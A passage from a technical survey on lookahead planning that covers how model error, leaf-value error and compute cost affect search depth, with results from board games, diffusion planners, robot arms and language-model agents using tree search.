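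The paper also explains why searching deeper can make a harmless prediction error harmful. Suppose the planner's value estimate rounds each predicted state to a grid. Small errors then don't affect the estimate as long as the predicted state falls in the same cell as the true state. But errors accumulate along a simulated path, so each further step is another chance for the prediction to land in a different cell.

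More search doesn't help when the planner's model predicts the same outcomes for the better action as for a worse one. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case with two starting actions, one that never earns anything and one that succeeds with probability p. In the planner's model, both always fail. The planner simulates N episodes for each action, gets zero every time and breaks the tie by choosing the worthless action, whatever the values of p and N. With the true probabilities and the same N, it would choose the useful action with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is 99.9% for p = 0.5 and N = 10.

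### Shorter horizons for scarce data

Planners often have to learn their models from experience, and a model's accuracy depends on how much experience went into it. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, asked how far ahead a planner should look with a given amount of data. They shortened the planner's view by giving it a smaller discount factor, $\hat\gamma$, than the one used to measure its performance, γ, rather than by cutting the search off at a fixed depth. The planner's effective horizon is $1/(1-\hat\gamma)$, which is 10 steps at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps at $\hat\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards more than a few effective horizons away hardly count.

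Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Suppose the planner has n samples of every transition. For rewards between 0 and 1, and except with probability ζ, its loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\hat\gamma}\right) + \frac{2}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\,w, \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi|}{\zeta}} .$$

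The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate learned model, and it grows with the square of the effective horizon. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that are optimal under $\hat\gamma$ for at least one set of transition probabilities. At $\hat\gamma = 0$ there is only one, which takes the largest immediate reward in each state, so errors in the transition data can't change the planner's choice. As $\hat\gamma$ rises, $|\Pi|$ can grow to $A^S$, the number of all possible policies.

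If $|\Pi|$ changes slowly, the bound is smallest when the effective horizon is about $1/(4w)$. Arumugam and colleagues estimated $|\Pi|$ for random environments with ten states and two actions. Their estimate grew slowly, roughly as $11e^{\hat\gamma}-10$, reaching only about 20 of the 1,024 possible policies at $\hat\gamma = 0.99$. With that estimate and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives these horizons.

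| Samples of each transition | Best effective horizon |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 steps |
| 10,000 | 11 steps |
| 100,000 | 33 steps |
| 900,000 | 100 steps |

Under the bound, a hundred times as much data supports a horizon ten times as long, but the experiment shows that the bound is far too cautious. Arumugam and colleagues repeated Jiang and colleagues' test on random environments of the same size, with γ = 0.99. Each action could lead to five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities. For each amount of data, they generated 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. They estimated a model from each dataset, solved it by value iteration at 11 values of $\hat\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99, and measured the loss of the resulting policy in the true environment.

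An intermediate value of $\hat\gamma$ worked best at every dataset size, and that value rose with more data. The largest datasets contained 500 transitions, about 25 per state-action pair. With so few samples, following the bound would mean using no lookahead, yet some lookahead clearly helped.

Arumugam and colleagues call this effect planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose plans whose rewards its model overestimates. If ten plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the reward of the plan that looks best is overestimated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A deeper search compares more plans, so it is more likely to find one with a large error in its favour.

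Other restrictions on the planner have the same effect as a shorter horizon. Arumugam and colleagues prove a general bound for a planner that considers only a limited set of policies. The planner's loss is at most the gap between the best policy in the set and the optimum, plus twice the largest difference between any of these policies' values in the model and in the environment. Enlarging the set can only lower the first term and raise the second.

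Arumugam and colleagues tried two restrictions besides the smaller discount factor. In one, the planner assumed that it would act at random some fraction of the time. An intermediate fraction worked best in the random environments, and the best fraction fell as the amount of data increased. They suggest that random actions make the distant future less predictable, which also shortens the effective horizon.

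The other test used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with four possible actions. The researchers trained a neural network on 40,000 episodes to predict the spacecraft's motion, then trained controller networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units inside that learned model. Larger controllers earned more reward in the learned model, but performance in the actual simulator fell once the controller had more than about 250 units. The horizon was the same throughout, so a more powerful search of any kind can cause overfitting.

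### What a fixed epsilon adds over time

An agent that keeps collecting data can reduce its model error, and then the accuracy of its planning becomes more important. Liu and colleagues identify two sources of error in RAFA. One is uncertainty about the environment, which comes from limited data, and the other is imperfect planning, which comes from limited computation. Their regret theorem has a separate term for each. Over T steps, and ignoring constant factors, the regret is at most

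$$\frac{(\kappa+1)\,L\sqrt{I}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,T \;+\; \frac{L\,I}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here L bounds the value function, and I is the expected information the agent gains about the environment during the run. The factor κ is large if the agent learns little from the states it visits about the states the best policy would visit. The planning error ε is the limit on the Bellman residual.

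The learning term grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so its average per step shrinks towards zero. The planning term adds at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ at every step. Suppose γ = 0.9, L = 10 and $(\kappa+1)\sqrt{I} = 2$. The learning term is then $200\sqrt{T}$. With ε = 0.1, the planning term is T, which overtakes the learning term after 40,000 steps and is five times as large after a million. With ε = 0.01, the planning term takes four million steps to overtake it. Improving the planner is therefore a poor use of computation early on, when most of the regret comes from what the agent has not yet learned, but becomes worthwhile later.

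Two variants of RAFA remove κ by encouraging exploration. One adds a bonus reward for actions with informative results. The other, called posterior sampling, plans in one environment drawn at random from those that fit the data. Goo and Hong analyse posterior sampling with exact planning, so that only learning error remains. For tasks of N steps with S states and A actions, they prove that regret over K episodes grows like $\sqrt{SAN^3K}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a lower-order term. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and 10,000 episodes, the square root is about 14,000, or 1.4 per episode out of a possible 10.

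In RAFA's theorem, the learning term doesn't depend on the planner's depth, so a deeper search can only improve the bound. The apparent contradiction with Jiang and colleagues' result arises because the learning term already covers the worst damage that model error can do over the full horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. A shorter horizon might reduce that damage, but the learning term would stay the same.

The theorem also assumes that the language model's predictions exactly match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. Under that assumption, errors fade as evidence accumulates. If a language model repeats the same mistake whatever feedback it receives, the mistake can cause a loss at every step, just as a fixed ε can. Liu and colleagues discuss a weaker assumption that adds an error term to the bound.

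### Errors that grow on the way up the tree

Lookahead can also mislead when the model is perfect but the leaf values are not. A chess program has the exact rules, but it must estimate who is winning wherever its search stops. In 1979 and 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found simple games in which searching deeper made a program's evaluations less reliable, an effect that became known as game-tree pathology.

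Looking further can make decisions worse in a simple model where players alternate, each position offers two moves, and every position is either won or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise. If the outcomes of neighbouring positions are independent, a 38% share of lost positions stays the same from level to level.

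Suppose the program misjudges 10% of the positions where its search stops, at random. One level up, a lost position looks won if the program misjudged either of the two positions below it, which happens 19% of the time. A won position looks lost only if the program overlooks every winning move, but 76% of won positions have only one, and the program misjudges about 7% of won positions overall. Combining won and lost positions, 11.7% of the backed-up values are wrong, compared with 10% where the search stops, and the error rate keeps growing further up the tree.

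| Levels of search | Share of root positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 25.4% |
| 8 | 32.2% |

Looking further can make decisions worse without breaking the rule that a backup never increases the largest error. When a position can only be won or lost, the largest error is as big as it can be from the start, and the rule doesn't limit how many positions are evaluated wrongly. There is also no discounting to shrink the errors.

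Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so real games must differ from this model. One difference, which Nau and Beal investigated in later work, is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. So a player with a big advantage usually has several winning moves, and the program has to misjudge all of them to choose a losing move. If every won position in the model had two winning moves instead of the usual one, four levels of search would reduce the 10% error to at most 0.5%.

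Judea Pearl pointed out in 1983 that real games also differ from the model because many lines of play end early, for example in checkmate, and the program can score a finished game exactly. A deeper search reaches more of these endings. Many evaluators also become more accurate as the game nears its end, whereas the model assumes a 10% error at every depth.

In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau and four colleagues tested two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found positions in each where deeper search led to worse decisions.

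### Language models that search an imagined world

When a language model acts as the simulator, it can be wrong about transitions, rewards and leaf values at once. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra search under these conditions. One of their environments was a text version of Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They made 90% of the squares holes but always left a safe route. The agent gets no map, so it can only find a hole by falling in, which ends the attempt and subtracts 1 from its reward.

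The comparison includes Tree-of-Thought, a method in which a language model proposes several next steps, scores them and searches the resulting tree. It also includes two agents that extract short facts from each attempt, such as "(1,0) is a hole", and put them in every later prompt. One of them searches ahead and the other doesn't. The table gives averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals. An agent that moved at random scored −32.

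| Method | Tokens per action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-Thought, depth 1 | 515 | −52 ± 25 |
| Tree-of-Thought, depth 2 | 1,531 | −58 ± 10 |
| Tree-of-Thought, depth 3 | 3,573 | −62 ± 3 |
| Tree-of-Thought, depth 4 | 4,391 | −61 ± 3 |
| Tree-of-Thought, depth 5 | 4,945 | −51 ± 3 |
| Learned facts, no search | 1,162 | 2 ± 18 |
| Learned facts, search depth 1 | 4,421 | 5 ± 12 |
| Learned facts, search depth 2 | 3,999 | 8 ± 9 |

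Increasing the search depth from 1 to 5 used almost ten times as many tokens, but the average return stayed about the same and below that of random moves. Wang and colleagues describe using more computation at inference to improve accuracy, but here the extra computation did not improve it. Tree-of-Thought had no record of the holes it had already found, so searching deeper only added steps through a lake with an invented layout.

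Facts made the returns slightly positive, though all three intervals include zero. The agent with facts and no search did about as well as the ones that also searched, and it used less than a third of the tokens. In one run that Holt and colleagues describe in detail, the agent fell into four different holes in its first four attempts, then reached the goal by the shortest route, six moves, in its fifth. An agent with no lasting memory kept falling into the same few holes and never reached the goal in 83 attempts.

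Search did improve results in ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks. Within 300 steps, the agent with facts and search completed a task 10.4 times on average, compared with 8.5 times for an agent with facts alone and 5.0 for an agent with neither. Search used about 11 times as many tokens as facts alone.

Holt and colleagues also varied the depth while keeping the facts, and found no consistent pattern. In a small crafting game, the average return was 294 at depth 1, 218 at depth 2 and 119 at depth 3. On the frozen lake, it was 6, 0 and 32. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude much about depth from either set of results.

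### A planner that mispredicts itself

A planner with a nearly exact model of its environment can still make bad decisions if it misjudges its own later actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict both what they will observe and what they will do. Such an agent plans k steps ahead and estimates the value of everything after that, its leaf values, by predicting its own behaviour.

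In a variant of the corridor, every cell has a second action, Back, which sends the agent to the worthless end state. Right is still worth 0.59 if the agent goes forward every time. Suppose the agent plans five steps ahead and predicts that it will choose Back on the sixth. Its best plan through the corridor ends in cell 5, where the predicted value is zero, so it takes Left for 0.4. The agent's model of the corridor is perfect, but its prediction about itself is wrong, and it never gets evidence of this because it never enters the corridor.

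Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can last forever. Their agents start from a Solomonoff prior, which spreads belief over all computer programs that might describe the world and gives more weight to shorter ones. For every fixed k, they construct an environment and a version of this prior for which the agent never settles on the policy that an unlimited planner with the same beliefs would choose. The agent can go up or down. Its predictions about the environment are as accurate as desired along every course of events that the environment allows, but it also predicts that it will go up, even after k downs in a row.

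The prior in this proof is contrived, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and Meulemans and colleagues chose one that makes the "always up" programs very short. The result still disproves a 2023 conjecture by Catt and colleagues that a condition ensuring convergence holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

Planning deeper fixes the problem in this construction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents eventually act almost optimally by their own beliefs if k grows without limit and the errors in their planning calculations shrink to zero. A larger fixed k is not enough, because for each k there is another environment where the agents fail to do so.

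## What deeper search has bought in practice

In the worst case, searching to a useful depth takes more computation than any computer can do. But planners that look only a few steps ahead still tend to do much better than planners that don't search at all. In maze navigation, robot arm control and question answering, extra search has usually raised the success rate, quickly at first and more slowly later.

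### Board games

The early evidence came from board games, mostly from programs like AlphaZero. In 2021, Andy Jones trained such programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones showed that a program can trade training compute for search compute and keep the same playing strength, as we would expect from the bound on leaf error.

Also in 2021, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues compared versions of MuZero that did different amounts of search. Shallow trees did about as well as deep ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks, and search helped most during training, when it gave the network better moves to learn from. Newer experiments use robots and language models, where simulating one step takes far more computation than simulating a move in a board game.

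### Mazes and robot arms

A diffusion planner generates a whole path at once, starting from random noise and removing it in small steps until a plausible path remains. Diffuser, the basic version, does no search. Monte Carlo tree diffusion (MCTD) cuts the path into segments and makes each segment a node in a search tree. For each new segment, the search either steers the model towards the goal or generates the segment without guidance. It evaluates the partial path by quickly filling in the rest.

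In *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured planning time and success for a simulated point moving through mazes of three sizes, on paths of up to 1,000 steps. Each figure is the average of 50 runs.

| Planner | Success: medium | Success: large | Success: giant | Seconds: medium | Seconds: large | Seconds: giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 58% | 44% | 0% | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
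| Diffuser, replanning | 60% | 40% | 0% | 41 | 55 | 138 |
| MCTD | 100% | 98% | 100% | 59 | 175 | 264 |
| MCTD, parallel | 96% | 100% | 100% | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Fast-MCTD | 100% | 80% | 100% | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Diffuser takes the same time in every maze and fails more often as the mazes grow. MCTD keeps succeeding but takes 4.5 times as long in the giant maze as in the medium one. A version of Diffuser that replans at intervals uses more computation but no search tree, and it spent more than two minutes on the giant maze without reaching the goal.

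Fast-MCTD runs many simulations in parallel and plans a coarse path that keeps only one state in every few. A simpler controller fills in the movements between them. In the giant maze, Fast-MCTD was 110 times faster than MCTD and also faster than Diffuser. Its success rate fell to 80% in the large maze, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the coarse model's training data having too few examples of some starting positions.

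More search time did not always preserve the success rate. When a robot arm had to arrange one, two or three cubes, MCTD with replanning succeeded in 100%, 78% and 40% of runs and took 9, 39 and 102 seconds. Diffuser succeeded in 78%, 12% and 8% of runs and took about six seconds each time. Search helped most with two cubes. With three, MCTD often used up its search budget before it found a workable plan.

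Almost all of the time goes into running the diffusion model. In the giant maze, choosing which node to extend and updating the statistics took 0.07% of the time in each simulation. The same is true of planners for real robots that simulate the future as video. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work with Cosmos, a large video-generating model, in which planning a single step ahead took up to several minutes per control update. A robot can't wait that long, so they trained a much smaller video model on a few hours of recorded play.

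WorldPlanner also reduces the computation needed for search. Each branch of its tree is a short sequence of actions instead of a single action, and the full tree search runs only at the start and when the robot strays too far from its plan. In between, a controller with a shorter horizon corrects the motion. Khorrambakht and colleagues report that planning did significantly better than imitating human demonstrations on a standard manipulation test.

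### Language-model agents

The first results for language models came from small puzzles such as the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 89% of the puzzles with a search breadth of 1 and 93% with a breadth of 2. GPT-4 has long been out of date, and the puzzle is a poor test of search depth because combining four numbers takes only three operations, so a three-step search covers the whole task.

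Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied longer tasks in which only poor planning could cause failure. The agent answers a question by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose links might lead from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The outcome of every move is certain, and the part of the graph given to the agent always contains a path to the answer, so model error can't cause failures.

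They compared four ways of choosing the next move, keeping the language model and the rest of the agent the same. The single-step agent takes the move that scores highest now. Beam search keeps several high-scoring paths. The third agent looks a little way ahead before choosing. The fourth, called FLARE, runs MCTS to a default depth of three steps, takes one action and plans again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard question sets, averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

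| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Shallow lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

FLARE's accuracy was 11 to 12 percentage points higher than the single-step agent's on every set, and much of that gain probably comes from the first move. The researchers built traps, first moves that score well but lead away from the answer. The single-step agent chose a trap 56% of the time, beam search 72%, shallow lookahead 24% and FLARE 18%. The three agents other than FLARE did equally well when forced to start with the right move, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. The start of the corridor has the same structure, with one decision that matters and a reward too far away for a short search to reach.

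Beam search tracks more paths than the single-step agent, but it did worse on the traps because it ranks those paths by the same misleading scores. It recovered from mistakes more often, though, in 11% of cases compared with 5% for the single-step agent and 30% for FLARE.

Search also substituted for model size. Llama 8B with FLARE beat Llama 70B without search in all six comparisons and GPT-4o without search in five of six, losing the other by a tenth of a point. These models are from 2024, so the accuracy figures are also out of date. Newer models learn more of this planning skill in training, so search may help them less.

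One of the paper's own results supports this. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks that Holt and colleagues also used, an agent that chose each action step by step completed 61.3% of tasks. Adding MCTS and carrying out the whole plan raised this to 73.5%, and FLARE, which replans after each action, reached 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without a search tree. Training and search produced nearly the same improvement, much as Jones found in Hex.

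### How much a short lookahead can lose

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that a planner with a short lookahead can lose a lot in an undiscounted task of N steps. In their environment, the agent chooses between a good action and a decoy once every H+1 steps. Both lead through H steps without reward, and then the good action pays 1 and the decoy pays nothing. An H-step search gives the two actions the same value, so the planner falls back on its step-by-step score, which favours the decoy. Over the whole task, the planner loses

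$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{H+1} \right\rfloor .$$

The worst-case loss is almost N−H, where N is the task length and H is the lookahead. This is far more than the paper's conclusion that the loss grows in proportion to N/H, which is correct only as a lower bound. In the earlier example, the agent chooses once between Left, which gives a single tiny reward, and Right, which gives nothing for H steps and then 1 on every later step. The planner takes Left and loses almost N−H. The loss can't exceed N−H, because a planner that replans with zero leaf values earns at least as much as the best H-step plan, and the remaining N−H steps are worth at most 1 each.

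| Lookahead depth, N = 100 | Loss in the paper's environment | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 99 |
| 3 | 24 | 97 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

The difference comes from whether the agent can recover from a bad choice. In the paper's environment, a bad choice adds 1 to the loss but doesn't worsen the options that follow, so a modest amount of depth removes most of the loss. When one early choice determines the whole outcome, each extra level reduces the loss by at most 1 out of 100 until the search covers the whole task. The experiment with forced first moves suggests that the knowledge-graph questions are closer to this second case.

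Another theorem in the paper needs a small correction before it can be compared with these depths. According to the theorem, one-step lookahead can achieve the best return in environments where step-by-step scoring earns nothing. But the proof adds the rewards of two consecutive steps, so the search depth is 2. A search that counted only the immediate reward would score the two actions equally.

### What a level costs when every node is a model call

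In the corridor, simulating a step means looking up an entry in a table. When a language model writes the next step of a solution, it has to generate a passage of text for each node. Suppose a step takes 100 tokens and the model proposes three next steps at every node. A complete tree has 120 nodes at depth 4 and 363 at depth 5, so the fifth level raises the total from 12,000 tokens to 36,300. A beam search that keeps the best three branches writes only 900 more tokens for the fifth level, but it may already have dropped the correct branch.

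Deeper nodes also take more computation than shallow ones, because the model has to process everything that comes before the new step. If it starts afresh at each step of a 20-step path, it rereads a total of 19,000 tokens of its earlier output to write 2,000. Caching, which stores the results of processing earlier text, removes most of this repetition.

Search also requires scoring the nodes. If a second model rereads the whole partial solution after every step, it reads 3,600 tokens along an eight-step path while the first model writes 800. Scoring then accounts for 82% of the tokens, or half if the scorer uses a cache. Wei and colleagues write that spending 20–30% of compute on evaluation gives robust gains across studies, but they cite no study that measured this, so it is best read as a rule of thumb. They also point out that many papers leave out the scorer's tokens, so published figures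 understate the compute that search uses.

According to the survey, tree search can take more than ten times the computation of greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer and always picks the most likely next token. Reported gains from MCTS methods over greedy decoding are often 10–40% where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but are usually marginal for open-ended writing.

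FLARE reduces token use in two ways. The language model limits the search to a few candidate actions at each node, and a memory reuses the scores of similar paths. With both, the agent answered 74.9% of questions correctly using about 21,000 tokens per question. Without the limit on actions, it needed 61,000 tokens to reach a similar accuracy, and without the memory it needed 34,000.

Whether a small model with search uses less computation than a large one without it depends on how many tokens the large one generates. Wei and colleagues approximate computation as proportional to tokens times parameters. By that formula, 21,000 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model take as much computation as 2,400 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model. A large model that answers in a few hundred tokens therefore uses less computation, though in these tests it was also less accurate.

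### What parallel search saves

Parallel search affects computation and waiting time differently, although Wang, Liu and colleagues treat them as a single quantity to trade against accuracy. For example, a search that runs 32 simulations eight at a time finishes in four rounds instead of 32. The user's wait is up to eight times shorter, but the model generates about as much text.

MCTS is hard to parallelize because each simulation chooses its path using the results of earlier ones. If eight simulations start together from the same statistics, all eight may follow the same path. The usual remedy is to count a simulation as a visit as soon as it starts, which lowers the exploration bonus along its path and sends the next one elsewhere. In the giant maze, Yoon and colleagues found that the original serial search took 264 seconds, while parallel search took 221 seconds without this adjustment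 and 13 with it. Success rates fell once more than about 200 simulations ran at the same time, because too many of them used out-of-date statistics.

Parallelism can't shorten a single path, because the model can't write step 5 before step 4 exists. At 50 tokens a second, an eight-step path of 100-token steps takes 16 seconds on any number of processors. More processors can widen a search without making the user wait longer, but each additional level of depth adds to the wait.

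Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, measured these effects on a server that answers many mathematics questions at once. They used language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and gave two of the four processors to the model that scores the steps. When they ran each search alone, adding parallel simulations reduced the waiting time less than proportionally, because a new tree has few branches to explore.

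On a busy server, parallel searches compete for the same processors. Kim and colleagues therefore combine parallelism with rules that stop a search when it has found a good enough answer or has little chance of finding one. Stopping on success cut the waiting time of the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of 1.38 on average, and the full system cut it by a further factor of 1.15. The full system also raised throughput in most tests, but with the 14-billion-parameter model on the easier workload, adding parallel simulations reduced throughput by a fifth because a few serial simulations would have been enough for most questions.

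The effect on accuracy was small. On 500 problems, the full system scored 74.8% with one model and 87.6% with the other, against 75.3% and 88.3% for serial MCTS. On 40 competition problems, it solved one fewer than serial MCTS with the first model and three fewer with the second, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Beam search solved fewer of the 500 problems than serial MCTS with both models and generated more text.

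### Why measured costs fall below the worst case

In FLARE's results, accuracy rose by about three points per doubling of the token budget. Without the limit on actions, raising the budget from 15,000 to 61,000 tokens increased accuracy from 69.5% to 75.4%. Without the memory, raising it from 22,000 to 34,000 tokens increased accuracy from 72.7% to 74.6%. If the gains continued at that rate, removing the remaining errors would take eight or nine more doublings, or between 15 and 30 million tokens per question.

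The share of wrong answers fell by about a fifth when the budget quadrupled, so halving that share would take something like 90 times as many tokens. At γ = 0.9, halving the guaranteed bound on a complete search's loss takes 96 times the work with two actions per state and 3.8 million times with ten. An entity in a knowledge graph can have dozens of links, so the measured growth in work looks much smaller than a complete search would need. The comparison is loose because it rests on only two budgets and a share of wrong answers is a different quantity from a value gap.

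The maze results suggest a similar difference. Yoon and colleagues give the worst-case computation for MCTD as the number of choices per segment raised to the power of the number of segments. With two choices, the 4.5-fold rise in planning time between the medium and giant mazes would allow only about two more segments, which is probably too few for the larger maze. They note that balancing the search between promising and neglected branches reduces the average computation, though it still grows exponentially.

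Guided planners search less of the tree by reducing both the branching factor and the depth in that formula. For a task with eight steps and ten possible actions at each, a complete tree has 100 million leaves. If a model proposes only three actions per step, the tree has 6,561. If each branch also covers two steps at once, as in WorldPlanner's short action sequences or Fast-MCTD's coarse paths, it has 81. A good evaluator reduces the depth further because it can give a promising position a high value before the reward appears.

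These savings remove the guarantee. Suppose the model includes the right action among its three proposals 95% of the time, and only one path, eight actions long, leads to the goal. The whole path is then available in 66% of tasks, and more search cannot raise the success rate above that. Grouping steps in pairs raises the limit to 81% if the model is just as reliable at proposing pairs. Such a limit would explain why beam search and shallow lookahead stopped improving early in the tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, although the scores these methods use could also be the cause. FLARE kept improving across the budgets they tested, and its remaining failures came mostly from exploring too little, going in circles or stopping too soon.

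The benchmarks are also easier than the environments in the lower-bound proofs, where nothing indicates where the reward is. In a maze, a path that ends nearer the goal is usually a better start, and it is often possible to tell whether a half-finished proof is on the right track. UCT's good results on random game trees and its failure on the 16-step chain reflect the same difference.

None of these experiments shows that a planner is epsilon-optimal in the sense of Definition 4.4, which is based on the worst starting state. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, a planner that always fails on one answerable question has a value gap of 1, even if it answers 90% of the others correctly. The perfect scores in the mazes come from 50 runs each, and a planner that failed 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50.

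## Deciding how long to search

Each extra level of search lowers the upper bound on a planner's loss but increases the computation required. Choosing a depth requires measuring both in the same units, by assigning each simulated step a penalty in units of reward.

### The best depth when every node has a price

Suppose the loss after H levels of search is at most $B\gamma^H$, where B is the limit with no search at all. A complete tree with b branches at every node has $b^H$ leaves. If each leaf costs c, the limit on the loss plus the cost of the search is

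$$B\gamma^H + c\,b^H .$$

The sum is smallest at the depth where a little more search saves exactly as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $B\gamma^H \ln(1/\gamma) = c\,b^H \ln b$, and solving for H gives

$$H = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{B\ln(1/\gamma)}{c\ln b}\right)}{\ln(b/\gamma)} .$$

Suppose γ = 0.9, each node has three branches, and B = 10, the limit for zero leaf values. If c is 0.000001, a million leaves cost as much as one full reward. The formula then gives a depth of 11.4, and the best whole-number depth is 11.

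| Depth | Limit on the loss | Cost of the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.78 | 0.002 | 4.79 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.06 | 3.55 |
| 11 | 3.14 | 0.18 | 3.32 |
| 12 | 2.82 | 0.53 | 3.36 |
| 13 | 2.54 | 1.59 | 4.14 |
| 15 | 2.06 | 14.35 | 16.41 |

Stopping too early is much safer than stopping too late. Stopping four levels short of the best depth adds 1.5 to the total, while searching four levels past it adds 13.

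Cheaper computing helps little. If the price falls tenfold, the best depth rises by $\ln 10/\ln(b/\gamma)$, or about 1.9 levels, and the truncation loss falls by about 18%. Halving the loss requires computing to be about 2,750 times cheaper. Better guidance helps far more. At the original price, a search that follows only 1.2 branches per node on average has a best depth of 54, where truncation loss and computing cost total about 0.05, provided that it never drops the best branch.

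The best depth can also be much smaller than the depth that makes a planner epsilon-optimal for a small epsilon. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes 44 levels, at a computing cost of about $10^{15}$, though no policy in this problem can earn more than 10. At γ = 0.99, where B is 100, the best depth is 12 and the limit on the loss is still 89.

The formula counts the computing cost of one search, but a planner that replans incurs that cost at every step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is ten times the cost of one search, which lowers the best depth from 11 to 9. The formula also uses the worst-case loss, while the actual loss can fall in jumps. In the corridor, searching levels two to five doesn't reduce the loss, and searching the sixth reduces it by 0.19. A complete six-level search takes 126 model calls, so it is worthwhile only if each call costs less than about 0.0015.

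### The value of a computation

A planner can often do better than a fixed depth by using what it has already found. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each search step as a decision with a value measured in real reward. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their 1991 definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the planner does that computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the planner should stop and act.

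Suppose there is a 50% chance that an obstacle blocks the corridor, which would make Right worthless. Right is worth about 0.30 on average, so an agent that stops now should take Left for 0.40. Simulating the whole corridor would reveal whether it is open. If it is, the agent switches to Right and gets 0.59. Otherwise it takes Left. The average rises from 0.40 to about 0.495, so the simulation is worth doing if its computing cost is less than about 0.095.

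If Left were worth 0.6, the same simulation would be worth nothing, because neither result would change the agent's choice. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that choosing computations by the amount of information they give can be arbitrarily bad for this reason. For example, suppose two actions differ in value by 0.0001 and the planner considers each equally likely to be better. Finding out which is better gives one bit of information and gains 0.00005 on average. Now suppose the planner must choose between a safe action worth 0.4 and one that has a 99% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 1% chance of being worth nothing. Checking whether the risky action is worth nothing gives about a twelfth as much information but gains 80 times as much, 0.004 on average.

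Tuisov also proves that, leaving aside computing cost, a computation never has a negative expected value, because the planner can always ignore the result. But this expected value is an average over the planner's own beliefs. A deeper search can still make a decision worse if those beliefs are wrong, as in the corridor whose model was wrong about one step, or if the planner is unlucky.

### Why the exact value costs too much

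To know exactly what the next computation is worth, a planner has to work out every possible result, what it would compute after each one, and what it would finally decide. Tuisov notes that solving the equations for this value is generally as hard as the original search. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) provides more accurate values than earlier methods, but reports that the large amount of computation they require limits their practical use.

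Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study an agent that must decide at each moment whether to think or act. They treat this choice as a second MDP, in which a state combines the agent's position in the world with the internal state of its planning program. Solving the second MDP takes at most polynomially more time than running the planner on the original MDP, but they consider the exact solution impractical for three reasons. It still takes appreciably more computing than solving the original problem. The agent must also decide how long to spend deciding whether to think or act, which is a third problem of the same kind, and so on indefinitely. Finally, constructing the second MDP requires knowing what the planner would do if it kept running, which may mean running it until it finishes.

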